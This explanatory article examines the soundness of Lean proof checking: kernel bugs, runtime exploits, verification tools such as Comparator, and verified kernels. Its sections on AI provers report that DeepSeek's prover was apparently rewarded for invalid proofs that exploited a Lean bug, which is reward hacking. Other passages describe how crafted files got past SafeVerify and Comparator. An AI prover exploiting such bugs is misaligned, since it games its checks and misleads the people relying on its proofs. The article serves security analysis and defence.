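Ilunga stresses that the kernel reasoned correctly from a false axiom, so this is not a soundness bug in the kernel. Anyone who ran `#print axioms` on the fake theorem would have seen the axiom listed, and so that the proof relied on compiled code. Trail of Bits found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

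A network certificate checker written in good faith would hardly ever read a byte at such a position, so this bug was unlikely to cause a false theorem by accident. The heap overflow found through lean-zip shows that the runtime can also fail on ordinary operations such as reading a file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention earlier bugs in Lean's code generation that also led to proofs of false statements, and advise against accepting `native_decide` in tests of AI provers without tight restrictions.

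### Programs that run while Lean checks a file

Lean files can contain programs as well as definitions and proofs. New tactics, for example, are programs that run whenever someone compiles the file. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. He recounts on his blog, Xena, that his computer then ran out of memory and Anthropic had to give him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

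Such a program can also interfere with Lean itself. Lean keeps all accepted definitions and theorems in a data structure called the environment, and low-level code can insert entries there that normal Lean code cannot create. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) presents a file that did this with a malformed number. The kernel's built-in shortcuts for arithmetic assume that every number in memory is well-formed, and they returned contradictory results for two comparisons involving this one. The file used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and the axiom report listed only one standard axiom.

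The file also passed lean4checker, which replays stored proofs through the kernel, and SafeVerify, which compares a submission with a reference file. Both tools read Lean's compiled module files. Lean loads these files straight into memory, so the malformed number was loaded unchanged.

SafeVerify was supposed to reject files containing "unsafe" definitions, which this trick requires, but it checked for them only after a replay step that had already left them out. The developer corrected the order within six hours. According to its description on Reservoir, Lean's package index, SafeVerify also does not check for substitute implementations, which Hanson's file used to bring the unsafe code into the proof.

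Whether the kernel was at fault depends partly on what counts as a soundness bug. Hanson was not sure that this case did, since the kernel received an object that should not exist. SafeVerify's developer thought the kernel's arithmetic should be more robust. Henrik Böving, who works on the checking tool Comparator, replied that repairing the arithmetic would not be enough, because an attacker who can place arbitrary data in the kernel's memory has many other ways to subvert it, and the kernel can't test every address it reads. He suspected that similar tricks would work on Rocq's kernel.

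### Comparator

Comparator did not accept Hanson's file. It converts a solution to text and rebuilds the proof from that text. The conversion turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, so the proof no longer worked.

The Lean Language Reference explains the whole procedure. The person who wants the result first writes a challenge file with the theorem's statement and a placeholder instead of a proof. Someone else, or an AI, submits a solution file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox, where any programs in it can do little damage, and exports the result as text. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that

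1. the statement and all the definitions it uses are the same as in the challenge,
2. every kernel selected for the check accepts the proof, and
3. the proof uses only permitted axioms.

A solution that redefines the plus sign fails the first test. A theorem that the kernel never checked fails the second, and one with an added axiom fails the third.

For a theorem about a neural network, the challenge file has to fix the weights as well as the property. Otherwise a solver could prove the property for a network that always outputs 0. Compiled evaluation is also a problem, because each calculation adds a new axiom, and Comparator rejects the proof unless someone permits that axiom. Permitting it means assuming the result of the calculation that was supposed to establish the property. The strictest available check therefore works mainly for network theorems small enough for a kernel to evaluate.

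Comparator's result can still be wrong if its own code has a bug, the sandbox is insecure, Lean's logic is inconsistent or all the kernels share a bug. It also cannot detect that the challenge file states the wrong theorem, as in Karazoupis's version of the Goldbach conjecture.

### Provers rewarded for invalid proofs

Developers often train AI provers by reinforcement learning, using Lean to check their proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup, in which the model writes 32 candidate proofs for each problem. A proof earns a reward of 1 if Lean verifies it and 0 if not, and training makes rewarded kinds of proof more likely. If the software around the kernel wrongly reports success, training reinforces whatever caused the false report.

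Ren and colleagues tested two versions of their model on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition. Unexpectedly, the small version, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 problems that the version with 671 billion did not. They presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, and noted that the small model often used certain functions for the sizes of finite sets.

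Within days, Lean users found invalid proofs among the published solutions. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced three of them to a defect in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used. The command `apply?` suggests lemmas to someone writing a proof. If it stays in the finished proof, it acts as a placeholder, and Lean should print a warning. These proofs also contained a type error, which stopped Lean before it reached the warning, and the placeholder suppressed the error message. Lean discarded the theorem and printed neither message, so the file seemed correct.

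These theorems never reached the kernel. Kim Morrison called the defect a user interface bug, because no other proof could use a theorem that Lean had discarded. The defect affected versions up to 4.12.0, and the developers fixed a related form in 4.20.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, reviewed the checks DeepSeek could have run. Compiling the files normally would not have revealed the missing theorems. Running lean4checker would not have revealed them either, because they were not in the stored files it reads. The command `#print axioms` would have returned an error because the theorem did not exist. An automatic grader for students' Lean homework also caught the problem, because it looks for each theorem in the assignment and reported this one missing.

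It is unclear how many of the 13 extra solutions were invalid. Rute found them suspicious because the functions that Ren and colleagues singled out can cause the type error that triggers the bug. *LeanTree* (2025) likewise suggests that the small model may have done better on such problems because it had learned to exploit `apply?`.

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, later tested the same small model on PutnamBench and examined the axioms behind every proof that compiled. Some proofs contained no visible `sorry` but depended on `sorryAx`. With 32 attempts per problem, they removed 4 proofs found by simple sampling and 11 found by a tree search. With 128 attempts, the numbers rose to 8 and 19. They conclude that a successful compilation is not enough to count a problem as solved, but do not attribute the higher counts to the search method.

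One participant in Rute's discussion advised developers to use the strictest checks during training, even if they are slower, because correcting a model after it has learned an exploit takes more effort.

Newer AI agents might also look for a bug in Lean when a proof is too hard. On 3 December 2026, Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen any agent try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky. This is consistent with the DeepSeek case, where training rewarded proofs that happened to trigger a bug and the model need not have been looking for one. Breitner's experience also can't include exploits that nobody noticed. The Lean Language Reference puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as malicious ones and recommends checking them with Comparator.

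## When a kernel accepts a false theorem

The errors caused by the string-slicing bug and Hanson's malformed number came from outside Lean's kernel. A kernel can also have a bug of its own that lets it accept a false theorem without added axioms or tampering. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration in Lean, describes a soundness bug as one that leads to a kernel-certified proof of `False`. By definition, `False` has no proof, and every other statement follows from it.

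### Contradictory rules and faulty code

A kernel accepts a false theorem either because the rules of its logic contradict each other or because its code misapplies sound rules. Checking the proof with an independent kernel helps only against faulty code, because a kernel that correctly applies contradictory rules will also accept the false theorem.

The first version of Per Martin-Löf's type theory, an ancestor of the logics of Lean and Rocq, had contradictory rules because it included a type of all types, which was therefore an element of itself. In 1972 Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from this, using an argument related to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not elements of themselves. Lean and Rocq avoid the problem by arranging types in an endless series of levels. In Lean, the type of natural numbers belongs to `Type 0`, `Type 0` belongs to `Type 1`, and so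 on, so no type contains itself.

Isabelle had a less obvious problem of this kind. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described a contradiction that its rules for definitions had allowed. A user could introduce a truth value c without defining it, and then give two definitions:

- T is the type whose elements are True and c.
- c is the statement that T has two different elements.

Isabelle once accepted a type T whose listed elements were True and c, where c was defined to be true exactly when T has more than one element. If c is true, both listed elements are True, so T has only one element and c is false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions, but it missed circles that ran through a type. Kunčar and Popescu proved that a stricter check rules out such contradictions.

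In 2015, a coding error came to light in Rocq, then named Coq. Its fast evaluator numbered the constructors of a data type, which are the basic ways to build an element, and confused some of them if there were more than 256. The evaluator could then show that two different constructors were equal, which contradicts a rule of the logic and so made `False` provable. According to Paulson, a number of other Rocq bugs came from how the kernel handles pattern matching in recursive functions.

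Lean's designers hoped that a simpler kernel would prevent soundness bugs. According to Carneiro's *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported one in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole release history. Lean 4 then added features to the kernel for speed, including arithmetic on large numbers and a richer kind of data type, and these introduced some soundness bugs.

AI models have made such bugs much easier to find. In March 2026, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of falsehood in proof assistants. The model found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Four months later, people using AI began to find them in Lean too.

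### A leftover variable

Patrick Hulin found bug #14484 with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. The bug concerned local variables. Someone writing a proof may say "let n be an even number", but n has no meaning once that part of the proof is over. The kernel must therefore check that no local variable remains in a finished definition. It did this for theorems and ordinary definitions, but not for opaque definitions, whose contents are hidden from later proofs. A leftover variable is dangerous in the same way as an assumption used outside the part of a proof where it was made.

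An attacker can exploit the bug only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator, which rechecks an exported copy of the proof in a separate process.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Repeating this from 6 gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

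On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust by Chris Bailey. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it as bug #14576. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the defect concerned data types. Lean users define a data type by listing its constructors. For example, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is nested because the type it defines, Tree, occurs inside another type, List. To handle it, the kernel makes a special copy of List that holds only trees.

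Some types also have phantom parameters, which are part of the type's name but have no effect on its elements. For example, a programmer might define Length(unit) as a type that stores a single number, so that nobody adds a Length(meter) to a Length(foot). When Lean's kernel made its special copy of a type, it dropped the phantom parameters without checking that they were well-typed. An attacker could put an ill-typed expression in one and use it to prove `False`.

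Nanoda did check the expression in Kumar's file that Lean's kernel never inspected, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated defect in how nanoda checked projections. A projection is an expression that takes one component out of a structure, such as the first number out of a pair. It includes the name of the structure's type, which nanoda did not verify.

Jeremy Chen had independently reported nanoda's defect, and the fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so the false proof passed nanoda only in outdated versions. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A third kernel, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, would not have helped, because its code for data types was ported from the official kernel and had the same bug.

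Ordinary Lean code cannot trigger the bug, because Lean's front end checks phantom parameters too. The attacker has to write a program that sends the definition directly to the kernel. Unlike #14484, the bug still worked after export to a separate process. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), it worked even against Comparator. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) demonstrates it with a proof of 0 = 1 whose axiom report is empty. The advisory lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected. If that is correct, the bug was already in Lean's kernel in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing there.

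### The bug hunt

After the Collatz affair, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes, which led to six fixes. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), which came out on 10 August, describe three of the mistakes as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness bug and two as neither. One of the soundness bugs was a name clash. The kernel gives the special copies of nested types names that contain `_nested`, and a file could define something else under such a name.

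Only one of the six, #14613, affected users of Comparator. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. For example, "some natural number is less than 2" can be proved using 0 or 1, and Lean treats the two proofs as equal. This is safe only if nobody can extract the number from the proof. Otherwise, equal proofs would have to contain equal numbers, and 0 would equal 1. The kernel must therefore distinguish statements from data. In #14613, it failed to recognize some complicated expressions that can denote the level Lean assigns to statements.

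Selsam went on searching with OpenAI's internal models, and Lean 4.34.0 (2026) closed three more routes to a proof of `False` in September.

Bug #14807 was another confusion of statements with data. When the kernel could not determine whether something was a statement, it treated it as a non-statement instead of rejecting the expression. This let a file extract data from a proof. Nanoda had the same bug and accepted the false theorem.

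Bug #14806 came from a shortcut in how the kernel reuses equalities it has already confirmed. Once it had confirmed a = b and b = c, it accepted a = c without testing it directly. The conclusion is true, but the kernel's equality test is incomplete and might fail to confirm a = c directly, so whether the kernel accepted an equality could depend on what it had checked before. A specially built file used this to obtain a data type whose induction rule did not match its computation rule. An OpenAI agent turned the bug into two different exploits, and nanoda rejected both.

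Bug #14838 was in Lean's runtime, like the overflow that the lean-zip fuzzers found. The runtime uses a 32-bit counter to track the number of references to an object. An attacker who created enough references could overflow the counter, causing Lean to free memory it was still using. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this could lead to a proof of `False`. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

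### Paulson and de Moura on large kernels

Paulson published his criticism of Lean's design on 30 July, five days after the false disproof appeared. He argues that systems that store proofs put far too much into the kernel. In set theory or higher-order logic, one assumes a few principles and derives the rest. To define a recursive function in Isabelle, for example, the software must prove that the function's arguments keep getting smaller in a suitable sense, and then that a function with the desired equations exists. Paulson compares this work to breaking rocks, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it cannot produce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has data types built in, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel.

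Paulson also rejects the argument that proofs are worth storing because independent programs can check them. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and in the Collatz case nanoda had failed too.

In his postmortem two days later, de Moura interprets the same events differently. The false proof needed one bug in each of two programs, and one of those bugs already had a fix. Nanoda caught all the mistakes from Selsam's first search. De Moura also rejects the suggestion that Lean should restrict which programs can run inside a Lean file. An attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory, so the kernel has to reject bad expressions by itself and in its own process. He thinks stored proofs make this separation possible.

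The table shows how independent kernels did on the five bugs that matter most for this argument.

| Bug | What went wrong in Lean | Independent kernels |
|---|---|---|
| #14576 | Phantom parameters went unchecked | Outdated nanoda accepted the Collatz file; the current version has neither defect; lean4lean had the same bug |
| #14613 | Some statements could pass for data | Nanoda caught it |
| #14806 | Equality test depended on earlier questions | Nanoda rejected both exploits |
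| #14807 | Data could leak out of a proof | Nanoda accepted it; lean4lean probably does not have the bug |
| #14838 | A counter overflowed | Kernels outside Lean's runtime were unaffected |

Paulson's remark about independent checkers now needs qualification, because nanoda has rejected false proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. However, someone had built those files to demonstrate a known bug. In slides shown in June, Lean's developers (2026) made the stronger claim that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. None of the release notes or postmortems from that summer describes a bug found this way. People found the bugs by having AI search for them. De Moura's claim about nanoda was correct for the first batch, but #14807 came later and led both kernels to accept a false proof.

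Paulson's explanation of where the bugs come from fits much of the record. #14576 arose in the code for built-in data types, and #14807 let data escape through built-in projections. HOL Light's much smaller kernel has neither feature. The explanation only partly fits #14806, because the mistake was in how the kernel stored equalities, though the file that exploited it used a built-in data type to reach a contradiction. It does not explain the overflowing counter, because any kernel depends on the memory management beneath it.

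Lean could move much of the code for data types out of its kernel. On 17 August, Breitner announced a tool, lean-inductive-models, that constructs any kind of Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the result obeys the usual rules. Paulson recommends this sort of work, and the tool also caught both exploits of #14806. A drawback is that the rules become equations with proofs, whereas the official kernel applies them automatically whenever it computes.

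Where Paulson's preferred design is weaker is in dealing with hostile proofs. An LCF-style system normally keeps no proof that somebody else could check in a clean process. To recheck a theorem, one has to run the proof script again, along with any other code the author put into the file. This mattered little when people mostly ran their own scripts, but it is a serious drawback for AI-generated proofs that nobody has read. (Paulson himself does not claim that Isabelle is free of bugs. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.)

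### Con-leche and con-ron

A proof that a kernel is correct would rule out whole classes of bugs instead of finding them one by one. HOL Light already has a verified version called Candle, and the MetaRocq project has produced a verified kernel for Rocq. Lean followed in October 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that version 4.35.0 comes with four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean and two new ones, con-leche and con-ron.

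Breitner began work in this direction on 30 July with a different plan. He wanted a checker that would justify each of its steps by a proof in set theory, which would give the user a second proof of each theorem in a simpler logic. With Claude's help he got a sizeable part of Mathlib through such a checker, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. The attempt also produced the tool lean-inductive-models.

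Con-leche instead has one general proof that every collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision.

In such a model, each type stands for a set, and each expression of that type stands for an element of the set. A true statement stands for a set with one element, and a false statement, such as `False` or 0 = 1, stands for the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of either, that proof would have to stand for an element of the empty set, which has none. The theorem rules this out. It cannot extend to files that add arbitrary axioms, because a file that assumes `False` has no model.

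The guarantee assumes that the set theory in which the model is built is consistent and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof correctly. Bugs in that kernel prompted the project, but an undiscovered bug would undermine con-leche's theorem only if its proof happened to contain an error matching that bug. Other kernels can check the same proof, which makes such an accident even less likely. Having con-leche check its own correctness proof would add little, because a faulty checker might accept its own faulty proof.

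On Mathlib, the verified kernel con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, Lean users used con-leche to check it.

Con-leche is written in Lean, so it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, including the code for large numbers. A defect such as the overflowing counter could affect it even though its algorithm is correct. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, the tool that turns Rust programs into Lean functions, to prove that con-ron carries out con-leche's algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so checking a proof with both kernels gives good protection against such bugs. The proof about con-ron depends on Aeneas, because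 a translation error could make the proof apply to a slightly different program.

Lean4lean, the older verification project, has a complete kernel that can check all of Mathlib, though Carneiro reports that it runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one. Its correctness proof has taken years. Work on the proof uncovered a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, but the proof did not yet cover data types when the Collatz bug appeared. De Moura writes that finishing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug. In October he expected the whole proof within a few months. By 3 December, according to Breitner, there were rumors that AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it. Lean4lean's proof will be valuable even after con-leche's, because lean4lean's code follows the official kernel closely, so a gap in the proof is likely to indicate a bug in both kernels.

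### Why an assumption always remains

Con-leche's theorem depends on the consistency of a set theory, and no further work could remove every assumption of this kind. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

Suppose con-leche accepts every proof that the rules of Lean's logic allow. Then a proof in Lean, without any assumption, that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False` would also prove that Lean's logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a proof can exist only if the logic is inconsistent. It would be poor evidence of consistency in any case, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

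A single Lean proof uses only finitely many of the levels that keep types from containing themselves. A proof that uses a higher level can in principle show that the part of Lean's logic with, say, five levels is consistent, though we then have to assume that the logic with the higher level is consistent. The same method works for any fixed number of levels, but no proof in Lean covers all the levels together.

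The set theory that matches Lean is ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, plus the existence of infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual ways of building bigger ones. Benjamin Werner and Carneiro had shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if this set theory is, but two theories can be equally consistent and still prove different theorems. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the stronger result that Lean can prove a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers exactly when the set theory can. Someone who trusts the set theory therefore has no additional reason to doubt what Lean's rules imply about such statements.

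Many safety theorems must be true if a consistent logic proves them. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) gives an argument for programs that also works for networks. Take the claim that a certain network, run in float32, never has an output above 3.7. If the claim is false, some input produces a larger output, and a calculation can confirm this. The calculation can be carried out within the logic, so the logic can prove that the claim is false. If the logic also proved the claim, it would be inconsistent, so a consistent logic never proves a false claim of this kind.

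The argument does not apply to a claim such as "this program eventually stops", because no finite calculation can confirm that a program runs forever. A consistent logic can prove false claims of this sort. One example is set theory with the added axiom that set theory is inconsistent. If ordinary set theory is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it cannot refute this axiom, so the new system is also consistent. But the new system proves that a program searching for a contradiction in set theory will eventually find one and stop, which is false.

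### What this means for a theorem about a network

According to de Moura's postmortem and the release notes, none of the kernel bugs described above would have affected engineers writing a proof about a network in good faith with Lean's standard tactics. Each bug requires either a program that bypasses Lean's front end or an input built to trigger it. An honest mistake in the proof would hardly ever take the exact form that one of these bugs lets through. Brossard still recommends rechecking existing proofs with a repaired kernel, and this takes little effort for a proof of moderate size.

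Honest users have more reason to be careful about arithmetic. A float32 weight has 24 significant binary digits, so the exact product of three weights can have 72, too many for a 64-bit register. Certificates for deep networks therefore require a lot of arithmetic on large numbers, which Lean normally does with a library called GMP. Since version 4.34.0, Lean has required GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in older versions of GMP can make Lean's results unsound in rare cases. The release notes give no indication that these cases require a hostile author. Rechecking the proof with con-ron or nanoda is an easy precaution, because neither uses Lean's runtime.

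People could also have run into the 2015 Rocq bug by accident. A standard benchmark for image classifiers has 1,000 classes, and a natural way to define them in Rocq is as a data type with 1,000 constructors. The faulty evaluator could then have treated two different classes as the same, and Rocq might have accepted a robustness proof that relied on it even though the classifier's output could change from one class to the other.

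AI-written proofs fall somewhere between accident and attack, because training by reinforcement learning does something close to trying thousands of variations until one passes. DeepSeek's prover may have learned to trigger a reporting bug this way without anyone intending it. A kernel bug that needs an elaborate construction is harder to hit by chance, but models can write programs that interact directly with the kernel, and a single success would earn a reward. Checking proofs with several kernels during training would remove most of the incentive to exploit such bugs.

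The remaining case is an author who wants a false certificate, such as a supplier whose controller has failed an honest test. Anyone relying on the certificate has to assume that the author knows about unreported bugs. In a comment that Brossard quotes, de Moura says "This is going to keep happening" about AI finding such bugs.

If two kernels each wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. Multiplying the rates like this is reasonable for honest mistakes, provided that neither kernel copied its code from the other, as lean4lean did for data types. It is not reasonable for a hostile author, who can look for one file that gets past both kernels, as the Collatz file did. Con-leche is harder to attack this way because its theorem covers every possible input. An attacker would have to find a defect in the compiler,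 runtime or hardware beneath it, and to get past con-ron as well, would need a second defect that works on the same file.

These checks are harder to apply to large proofs. `lake check --paranoid` runs all the kernels that come with Lean, but de Moura writes that the current method of exporting proofs to them does not scale to the largest projects, such as Anthropic's 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem. Network certificates can also be large, and if someone uses compiled evaluation to save time, the additional kernels do not recheck that part of the calculation.
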